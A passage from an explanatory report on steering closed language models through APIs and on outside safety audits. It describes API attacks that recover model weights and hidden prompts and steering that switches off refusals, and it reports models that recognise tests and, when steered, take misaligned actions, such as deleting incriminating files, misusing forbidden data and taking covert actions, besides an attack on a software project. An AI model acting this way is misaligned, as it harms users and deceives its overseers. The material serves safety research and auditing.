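The third row of scores is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the second minus the first. Every row the customer collects will be a combination of two rows, so the customer can infer that the activations have two numbers. With Llama 3 8B, each row would have 128,000 scores, but only 4,096 rows could be independent. Real APIs return probabilities instead of scores, but the logarithms of the probabilities are the scores minus a constant for each row, which changes the number of independent rows by at most one.

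In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini used a method of this kind on OpenAI's commercial API. For under $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two small models, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's activations. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

Letting customers read activations directly would reveal much more about the model. A single activation shows the model's width, and a competitor could use matched activations from neighbouring layers to train a copy of each layer separately, which is probably easier than imitating the whole model from its outputs.

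A customer could steer a model without seeing its raw activations. The provider could accept two sets of example texts, compute the difference between their mean activations, store the result as a vector and return only its name. The customer would apply the vector by name and choose its strength. Fear of leaks is therefore a strong reason not to let customers read raw activations, but only a weak reason not to offer this service.

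Activations also reveal the text that produced them. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier proof that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in a language model. Someone who can run the model and read its activations can use this to reconstruct an unknown prompt one token at a time, by testing which token produces the matching activation at each position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million tests, whereas the number of possible prompts of that length has over 500 digits.

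Raw activations could expose text that customers can't otherwise see. Many services add hidden instructions before the customer's prompt, and OpenAI provides its models' reasoning only in encrypted form. Withholding the activations for those hidden tokens would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the activations of later tokens depend on everything before them. A provider that wants to protect its models' reasoning from competitors therefore has a sound reason to withhold raw activations, but that reason applies less to averages that stay on its servers.

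### Misuse

Being able to change a model's activations could let a customer switch off its refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did in open models. It could also put the model into states that the provider's usual safety tests never reach. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt could produce a given steered activation. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of those points will almost never give exactly another.

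A model that refuses every harmful prompt in testing might therefore comply when steered. Mishra and colleagues also emphasise that a successful steering attack doesn't show that users who can only send text could do the same. But the proof concerns exact internal states, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that produces much the same behaviour.

Goodfire's service shows how a host might limit misuse. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes removing features linked to harmful, explicit or malicious content, and filtering user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Goodfire's experience is only a partial guide to closed models, because anyone determined to misuse Llama could have avoided the safeguards by downloading the model.

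A menu of approved features is also easier to police than vectors supplied by customers. Rejecting any vector that resembles the model's refusal direction would be an unreliable safeguard, because a vector can work without resembling the model's own direction, as Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment vectors did in Gemma. Filtering the output avoids this problem, because a filter can check a steered reply in the same way as any other text.

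The risk of misuse justifies restricting write access to a model's activations, but not necessarily denying it to everyone. Providers have accepted a similar risk with fine-tuning, which can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Cost and upkeep

Steering adds very little computation. Llama 3 8B uses about 16 billion operations to process one token, roughly two per weight. Multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by α and adding it to an activation takes 8,192 operations, about one two-millionth as many.

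A provider could steer each customer's requests differently while serving many customers at once. To save time, a server processes tokens from many requests together, loading each weight matrix once for the whole batch. Each token still has its own activation, so the server can add a different vector to each one, and zero for customers who don't want steering. Programs like those NDIF accepts are harder to accommodate, because the server has to run different operations for different users between layers. A provider could avoid most of that difficulty by letting customers only add a stored vector.

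Caching is more of a problem. Steering the prompt tokens at layer 15 changes the keys and values in the later layers, so the server can't reuse a cache from an unsteered request with the same text. It has to build a separate cache for each combination of vector and strength. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a customer would pay ten times as much for input that could otherwise have come from the cache. If the customer steered only the reply, the server could still reuse the prompt's cache. Reading activations also produces extra data, but the amount is small if the server saves only what the recipe needs. One activation for each of 256 example texts comes to about 2 megabytes in Llama 3 8B.

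Maintaining steering vectors may be a larger obstacle than the computation they require. A vector is reliable only in the model it came from, so customers would have to rebuild or retest their vectors whenever the provider replaced a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. Customers of its fine-tuning service already face the same problem when a base model is retired. A provider could rebuild the vectors itself from the saved example texts, but it would still need to check that each one had the intended effect.

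Customers may also see little benefit in a service that ties them to one version of a model. In 2024, Goodfire noticed that its customers preferred adjusting prompts and moving quickly to newer models over fine-tuning. The company saw this as an opportunity for steering, which is faster to set up than fine-tuning, but it has since withdrawn its steering API.

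## Can prompts, output probabilities or fine-tuning replace steering?

Prompts, changes to output probabilities and fine-tuning can reproduce much of steering's effect on a model's text, and a good prompt often works better than steering. These methods don't put the model into the same internal state, though, so they can replace steering for a company that only wants shorter replies but not for a researcher who wants to know what a particular direction does inside a model.

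### The same words from a different state

Using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply into the prompt and told the unsteered model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations over those words still differed from the activations during steering.

The toy model from the first section shows how this can happen. Its steered state (2.5, 1.5) has a score of 1, so the model writes "wonderful" with a probability of 73%. A prompt that produced the state (6, 5) would give the same score, because only the difference between the two numbers affects the output. Real models use far more of the activation, but different states can still lead to the same text.

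### Why no prompt reaches a steered state exactly

Mishra and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly.

The argument is simplest when the steering vector v is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. All possible prompts can be listed one by one, even with no limit on their length, so they can produce only countably many activations. The chance that the steered activation h + v equals any particular one of these is zero, and countably many zeros add up to zero, so the probability that any prompt can produce h + v is also zero.

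Real steering vectors aren't random. A difference of means depends on the same weights as the activations, so a match might be built in. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the weights as random, since training starts from random weights. For two prompts s and s′ they define

g(Θ) = ‖activation of s′ − (activation of s + v)‖²

where Θ stands for the weights, and v is the difference of means computed with those weights. A match requires g to be zero. Because g is a particularly smooth kind of function (real-analytic), it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of falling in it. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is above zero, which rules out the first possibility. They rely on earlier work to extend the result from random weights to trained ones. They also show that a vector designed to force a match at one token almost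 surely fails to produce one at the next.

Their experiments used three models with up to about 1 billion weights, two steering vectors and ten prompts per vector. A token-by-token search recovered every prompt from its unsteered activations, but always failed at the first token when the activations were steered. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and it produced unsteered replies.

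The theorem rules out an exact match but not a close one. Fractions, like prompts, are countable, so a random point on the number line is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how close prompts can get.

The proof also assumes perfectly precise numbers. With 16 bits per number, one Llama 3 8B activation can take about 10^19,728 values, which is fewer than the number of possible 3,900-token prompts. Counting alone therefore can't rule out an exact match on a real computer, though it gives no reason to expect one. The experiments gave similar results in a Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

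Steering can bring a model's activations close to those a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate the effect of a prompt that makes Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic. From layer 10 onwards, steering matched that prompt's activations more closely than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. But they had trained the method to match them, and steering with an ordinary difference of means may produce activations much further from the prompted ones.

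### Searching for a prompt that comes close

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis by Batuhan Akar that appeared online in November 2026, searches for text that imitates a steering vector. The main example is a vector that makes a model answer English prompts in German. Akar adds the vector at four layers, on the formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply, and records the activations. An automatic search then looks for 20 tokens to put after the prompt that make this sum as small as possible:

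Σ ‖activation with the added text − steered activation‖²

The sum runs over the four layers and the formatting tokens. No one steers the model while it answers.

With a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 87% of the time, two Qwen3 models 97% and Llama-3.2-3B 100%. Steering Gemma directly on the same tokens gave 90%, so the suffixes came close to the effect they were designed to reproduce. They matched steering less well on the other behaviour in the thesis.

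These results don't contradict the theorem, because the search only reduces the distance to the steered state. In the runs that Akar tracked, the distance fell quickly and changed little after about 100 steps. The suffixes seem to push the model in a similar direction. When Akar averaged the suffixes' changes to Gemma's activations and used the average as a steering vector, the model answered in German 80% of the time.

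Part of the remaining distance comes from having to use real tokens. Akar also let the search use arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, which an API that accepts only text wouldn't allow. At half the usual steering strength, this raised Gemma's rate of German replies from 53% to 97%. At the usual strength the advantage was small in Gemma, and Qwen3-1.7B did worse with arbitrary vectors. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token eliminated the effect.

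The main obstacle for an API customer is that the search has to read the model's activations. The customer would have to find a suffix in an open model and hope that it works in the closed one. To test transfer, Akar searched for a single suffix that worked on 20 prompts, then tried it elsewhere.

| Suffix found in | New prompts, same model | Smaller or similar-sized relative | Larger relative |
|---|---|---|---|
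| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | 65% | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, reworded by GPT-5.5 | 97% | 83% | 100% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as fluent text halfway through the search. This may have helped because any capable model can follow a readable suffix as an ordinary instruction. If so, the suffix transferred through its meaning rather than by matching Gemma's internal state. Simply asking for German replies would presumably work too. All the transfers were between models of the same family, and none involved an API-only model.

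### How well prompting competes

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same tasks. The model has to answer an ordinary request while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Another language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept (c), how relevant it is to the request (r) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

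score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The combined score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the request gets a zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

Wu and colleagues found that prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The table shows some of their scores with vectors built at layer 20, along with later results from Heyman and Vandeputte.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
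|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate prompting, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| The same, but with strength set token by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On AxBench, the usual difference-of-means method did far worse than a prompt, but fixed vectors trained for the purpose did about as well as one. AxBench is therefore good evidence against using a difference of means for this kind of task, but weak evidence against steering in general. Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, whose low scores depended partly on the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to choose and name the features.

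AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods in the same two Gemma models on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also doing more damage overall. That includes Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, which beat prompting on AxBench. The result depends on how Yang and colleagues combine the kinds of damage into one number. They still see a use for steering because its strength can be adjusted to push a concept very hard.

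Prompts may also suit the task of bringing up a named concept, since it is easy to describe in words. *One Token Can Be Enough* tested other tasks on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer to a maths problem. Steering did better at making models decline harmful requests and give the final answer in plain text. The two formatting tasks suggest that prompting works less well when it has to override a model's default behaviour, since the models already seem to box mathematical answers.

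Heyman and Vandeputte's results for personality traits such as sycophancy also slightly favour steering. At the same level of coherence, their best steering method scored 84 out of 100 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72 for prompting, and the two approaches scored nearly the same in two Llama models. Prompting did better on formatting instructions in Gemma-2-9B, which complied 86% of the time with prompting and 72% with the best steering method. Using both raised compliance to 93%.

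A prompt also takes little memory. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that a 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory a model needs for a 4,096-token conversation. The share shrinks as the conversation grows. A more serious weakness, which Wu also points out, is that a user can write text that overrides the prompt.

### Trading examples for steering strength

The Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues predicts how much prompting it takes to replace a given amount of steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B yes/no questions from personality tests, preceded by up to 128 examples of answers in character, and steered it towards or away from the same character. Their fitted formula is

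log odds of an answer in character = aα + b + γN^(1−p)

where α is the steering strength and N the number of examples. The constant b gives the model's initial reluctance, a and γ set how much steering and examples count, and p makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and p = 0.5. The log odds are then 2α − 6 + √N, and the model is equally likely to answer in or out of character when the log odds are zero. Reaching that point takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2, so a steering strength of 1 replaces 20 examples. In the real experiments, the formula's predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

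The formula has been fitted mainly to behaviours with two possible answers, and it fails at high steering strengths. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect, so it could not substitute for examples in the prompt.

Mishra and colleagues object that steering and prompting can't work by the same mechanism, since prompts don't produce the internal states that steering does. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts only the probability of an answer, and the toy model shows that many different states can give the same probability. Their account can therefore be right about behaviour even if "belief" doesn't correspond to any single thing inside the model.

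### Changing the output probabilities

The last step before a model picks a token turns a score for each token into a probability. Someone who can change the scores can favour some words over others without touching the layers that produced them. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, used this to control reading level and politeness. They first count how often each token appears in texts with the desired quality and in other texts:

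token score = (log odds in the desired texts − log odds in the others) / standard error

At each step, the program takes the model's most likely next tokens, picks those with the highest token scores, and adds a constant δ to the model's own scores for them. This multiplies the odds of each favoured token against any unfavoured one by e^δ.

Suppose the candidates are "utilise" at 60%, "use" at 30% and "employ" at 10%, and the aim is easy reading. Setting δ to 1.5, the value that worked best for reading level, multiplies the weight of "use" by about 4.5. Its probability rises to 66%, while "utilise" falls to 29% and "employ" to 5%. The program never promotes a simple word to which the model assigns a low probability in that place.

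An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite texts for one of three reading levels. GPT-4o judged that 84.5% of the results were at the right level with the method they tested, compared with 37.1% with prompting. Guessing would give about 33%. This isn't a fair test of prompting, because they used the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions. They also point out that the method controls only how a text is written, not what it is about.

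Changing token scores has the same effect as steering at the very end of the network. If W is the matrix that turns the final activation h into scores, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv

Ignoring normalisation, adding a steering vector v at the last layer changes the token scores by the same amounts, Wv, for every prompt. A customer who could set a fixed adjustment for every token could reproduce this effect exactly. The vector that improved maths scores mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word was added at the last layer.

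A vector added at layer 15 of Llama 3 8B passes through 17 more layers, and its effect on the output scores depends on the prompt. Making a model less sycophantic, for example, sometimes means making it more likely to answer "no" and sometimes "yes", and a fixed adjustment to the scores of those two words can't do both. Changing the scores affects later computation only through the words the model writes.

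An and colleagues' method also needs the list of likely candidates at every step, which OpenAI's strongest models don't provide.

### Writing the behaviour into the weights

A fine-tuning service can train a behaviour into a model if the customer can demonstrate it in examples. To get concise replies, a customer could collect prompts, have the model answer them under an instruction to be brief, and submit the prompts and answers for training with the instruction removed. The fine-tuned model should then be brief by default. The customer doesn't need a steering vector or access to activations, but the provider must offer fine-tuning for that model and accept the examples.

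Inside the model, the result can be much like steering. In its simplest form, LoRA changes a layer's output by

b(a · h)

where a and b are trained vectors and h is the activation. If a · h is always between 0.9 and 1.1, LoRA adds almost the same vector to every activation. If it varies between −1 and 1, LoRA pushes different inputs in opposite directions, which a fixed vector can't do.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found a case of the first kind in models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike the training examples. The researchers measured how LoRA changed the activations at 20 tokens, extracted the common direction and used it as a steering vector. At early layers, the vector worked as well as LoRA on one task, though its results varied more and carried over less well to new kinds of question.

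Training only a bias is even closer to steering, but not identical to it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that a bias usually acts before a layer's output joins the residual stream, while a steering vector acts afterwards, so training updates the two differently.

Fine-tuning can also do more than a fixed vector, especially when the model has to learn something new. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* compared the two methods for teaching image generators the faces of six fictional people. Steering vectors achieved 68% to 83% of fine-tuning's improvement in likeness. Sinii and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage on maths problems to its finer control over what each layer adds to the residual stream.

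First, the customer loses the ability to adjust the strength of the change. Anyone who holds the weights can multiply a LoRA's change by any number, much as they would scale a steering vector, but a fine-tuning service normally returns a model with one fixed strength. A customer who wanted slightly less brief replies would have to change the examples and train again.

Removing the behaviour is also less flexible. The customer can send the next request to the original model, if the provider still offers it, but can't switch the behaviour off in the middle of a reply. Switching steering off early can be useful. *One Token Can Be Enough* found that steering for only one or five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect and did less harm to the model's other abilities than steering throughout.

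A customer who fine-tunes a model through a service also learns little about how it produces the behaviour. Steering experiments with control vectors can show that a particular direction influences the behaviour, whereas a fine-tuned model that gives brief replies shows only that the training worked. The change might amount to adding a single steering vector, as in the study of out-of-context reasoning, or something quite different, and the customer would need to see the activations to find out.

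## What do these limits mean for safety research and outside audits?

An AI company's safety researchers can steer its closed models, but outside auditors usually can't. This matters most when a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, because steering is one of the few ways to estimate what it would do if it didn't recognise the test.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic tests its models with invented scenarios in which a model could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, often replied that the scenario looked like a test. Models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful, so a good score might mean that a model behaves well everywhere or only in tests it recognises. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, could not rule out that Sonnet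 4.5's deception rates were low at least partly because it recognised the tests.

Excluding replies that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because a model's activations may reflect signs of a test even when its reply doesn't mention them. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's researchers looked for such signs by comparing the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. They used a sparse autoencoder to pick out features at the middle layer, then measured which had become more active on the test scenarios. Several of the ten features whose activity increased the most were for fake or fictional content.

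They also exaggerated the difference between two models when choosing each token:

amplified scores = new scores + α · (new scores − old scores)

An α of −1 gives the old model's behaviour, 0 gives the new model's, and 1 goes past the new model by the full difference between the two. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned being tested, and often did so earlier in its replies. In one scenario it mentioned this when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that the ordinary model had also picked up signs of a test. This method needs no activations, but it needs both models' scores for every possible token, which API customers can't get either.

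The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests to find out whether that recognition affected its behaviour. They used 14 vectors. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token, choosing the strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the text coherent. They excluded garbled replies.

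The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios. A misaligned action is the harmful action that the scenario is designed to elicit from the model.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
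| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented temptations, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions. Subtracting ten random features of the same length reduced mentions of tests less and led to no misaligned actions, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers had not rescaled the four prompt-pair vectors to that length, so the control is a fair comparison only for the other ten, which are feature vectors.

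Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. The research sabotage results support this well, since steering closed only a few points of a gap of more than 40. The invented temptations give weaker support, because the most effective vectors closed 8 or 9 points of an 11-point gap. With only 100 scenarios, 9 misaligned actions are also compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%. These scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, which might be why recognising them mattered more.

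In a further test, the researchers had another model play the user and the environment over several turns. Sonnet 4.5 refused to train a system on private data marked "do not use", but when they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the rules. In this test, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more prominent in the model's processing.

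Researchers can't easily tell how closely a steered model resembles the same model in real use. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without first writing out any reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for an unsteered model that misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledged that steering might have impaired its reasoning. The results with random features make general damage a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out more specific damage. For example, suppressing a model's "fake or suspicious content" feature might make it less wary of fraudulent requests from both testers and real users. It would then behave worse than the unsteered model does in deployment.

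### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

Anthropic later ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and again found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it 6.5% of the time and said that it recognised one 0.8% of the time. In another analysis, such descriptions of the activations showed signs of recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

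These measurements require only read access, but they can't show whether the recognition changes what the model does. Usama and Chang's experiments showed that models barely use some of the information a probe can find in them, so testing for an effect requires an intervention.

Researchers can also intervene by editing a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Unlike steering, editing text produces only activations that a sequence of tokens can produce. But it can't remove a model's recognition that it is being tested if the model never writes that down, and customers can't edit the encrypted reasoning of OpenAI's current models.

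Models seem to be recognising tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, but lists as one limitation of this argument that test recognition may be more widespread than the company believes.

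### What outside evaluators have been able to check

Outside evaluators who can only exchange text with a model can't repeat these experiments. They can count how often it mentions a test, more reliably if they have access to its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists Apollo Research, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

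METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR also received evidence that Anthropic had not published (METR, 2026). According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, the reviewers were "uncertain" whether they agreed with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, partly because invented scenarios reveal less when a model can recognise them as artificial.

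METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

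Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, but it contained examples missing from the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. A reviewer who has only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't repeat the measurements. A reviewer of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for instance, could object that Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, but could not try other strengths or add a control for the prompt-pair vectors.

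Anthropic has since given a team from METR much deeper access, which it announced as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). If that includes the access Anthropic's interpretability researchers have, the team could run its own steering experiments. Anthropic presented the arrangement as a way to be accountable without publishing information that could help malicious actors or competitors.

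Such access helps the evaluator more than the public. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the reasoning themselves.

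Companies often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, which is the usual alternative to examining its internals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that this method is becoming less reliable because several of the properties it depends on are weakening.

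Text alone can leave the reason for a model's behaviour unclear, as one of AISI's own tests shows. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test with internet access. In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved, or they may behave better because they recognise the scenario. An evaluator able to steer them away from that recognition could see whether the attacks returned.

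### The case for deeper access, and the objections

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the first full case for giving auditors more than text access. They distinguished black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which includes a model's weights, activations and gradients. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and tested the model. They mainly argued that black-box tests miss failures and reveal little about what causes the failures they find. White-box access allows stronger attacks and more informative diagnoses.

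Evaluation awareness strengthens their case. An auditor with text access can add scenarios and make them more realistic, but the model's replies may not reveal whether the extra realism worked. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that a model recognises black-box tests and that this materially affects the results. That assumption is too strong to apply to every test, since steering had no effect on the financial crimes scenarios. It is more reasonable as a warning against relying on a good score before someone has tested whether evaluation awareness explains it.

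The main objection to giving auditors deeper access is that it makes a model easier to copy or misuse. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which summarises the 2024 paper, treats these risks as serious but points out that other industries, such as cybersecurity, have solved similar problems. An auditor could work in a secure room, or use software that analyses the model's internals without letting anyone copy them.

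Evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If an auditor runs a steering experiment on a developer's servers, the developer could record the test scenarios and train its next model on them. That model would probably do better on those scenarios even if its general behaviour had not improved.

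*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a technical way around these objections. It combines three parts:

- Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data protected while a program processes it, and can let an outsider verify which program is running.
- A standard interface lets evaluators request particular measurements of the model's internals without receiving its raw weights.
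- A controlled exit limits how much information leaves the system.

Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 would need only a few operations from such an interface. The auditor would submit pairs of texts, have the system build a vector from each pair, and request replies after subtracting either that vector or a random one of equal length at several strengths. The interface would have to return only the replies and a few measurements. The proposal assumes that companies won't grant access to internals because it could expose their trade secrets. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that at least one company will accept some of that risk when it trusts the evaluator, although such trust is harder to extend to many auditors.

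External evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Earlier access would also help with steering experiments. When Anthropic repeated its experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, some vectors pushed the rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's, while the final version's rate never exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic used this comparison as evidence that training had improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Auditors would need access to both versions to make the same comparison.

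### What rules and pledges provide

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring access of this kind. Companies can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. According to Apollo Research, the code's definition of "adequate access" for a company's own evaluators includes raw reasoning, activations, gradients and token scores, where appropriate. That access would be enough to build a steering vector but not to apply one.

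Apollo wants governments to clarify what access outside evaluators should receive under the code. It proposes that they get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. Under this proposal, a company that uses steering internally to make a model less likely to recognise tests would have to offer outsiders an equivalent steered version. Evaluators could run new scenarios on that version, but they would need more access to check the steering vector itself, because they would have to vary its strength and compare it with controls.

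In the United States, companies have mostly decided for themselves what evaluators may see. Apollo argues that without deeper access, test awareness could undermine the aims of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That could mean anything from sharing a report to allowing steering experiments, depending on the terms each company agrees to.

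### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't access a closed model's internals can experiment on an open-weight model instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it is good evidence that open models are capable enough for realistic experiments. It is little help in predicting whether a particular closed model would respond to steering in the same way.

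The tendency to recognise tests, for example, may not carry over from one model to another. In Sonnet 4.5, the related features grew stronger during post-training, and each company has its own post-training data and methods. Two models with the same benchmark scores could therefore differ greatly in how often they recognise a test and how they respond.

Open models are more useful for checking a method than for predicting a closed model's behaviour. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation, as part of a project similar to Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it sees no signs of a test, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour or something worse. Nobody knows the equivalent behaviour for Sonnet 4.5. A method that fails on the open model deserves little trust on the closed one, and even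 one that succeeds still needs testing there.

Outside auditors can also examine open models in their own right, since many companies use versions that someone else has fine-tuned. Syed recommends building a new vector in each model, because the misalignment vectors he transferred between model families failed their controls. The vectors built within each model also worked on prompts he had not used to build them. On 12 new tasks, for example, subtracting the vector cut the number of replies with unwanted code from 9 to 3 in Qwen and from 7 to 1 in Llama.

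Any such audit should include Syed's check that the vector wasn't just a sign of fine-tuning. He fine-tuned another copy of Qwen in the same way, but on secure code. The resulting direction separated that copy's activations from the original model's no better than chance, compared with 99.6% accuracy for the insecure-code version. The measured shift was exactly zero. This is surprising because fine-tuning normally moves activations at least slightly, so the check is worth repeating.

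Lack of access to internals also makes it hard to apply results from open models to closed ones. The maps that Armstrong and colleagues used to transfer refusal vectors require activations from both models. Without the closed model's activations, a result from open models is a prediction about the closed model that only the provider, or an evaluator with the provider's permission, can test.

### Drawing conclusions from a steering test

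An auditor who fails to bring out a dangerous ability by steering has not shown that the model lacks it. The vector may be wrong or the strength too low, as may have happened in the first attempts to steer password-locked models. A vector can also work in only one direction. Syed's vectors removed much of the unwanted code when he subtracted them from the fine-tuned models. When he added them to the original models, the number of replies with unwanted code rose from 4 to 14 out of 115 in Qwen and did not rise in the other three models.

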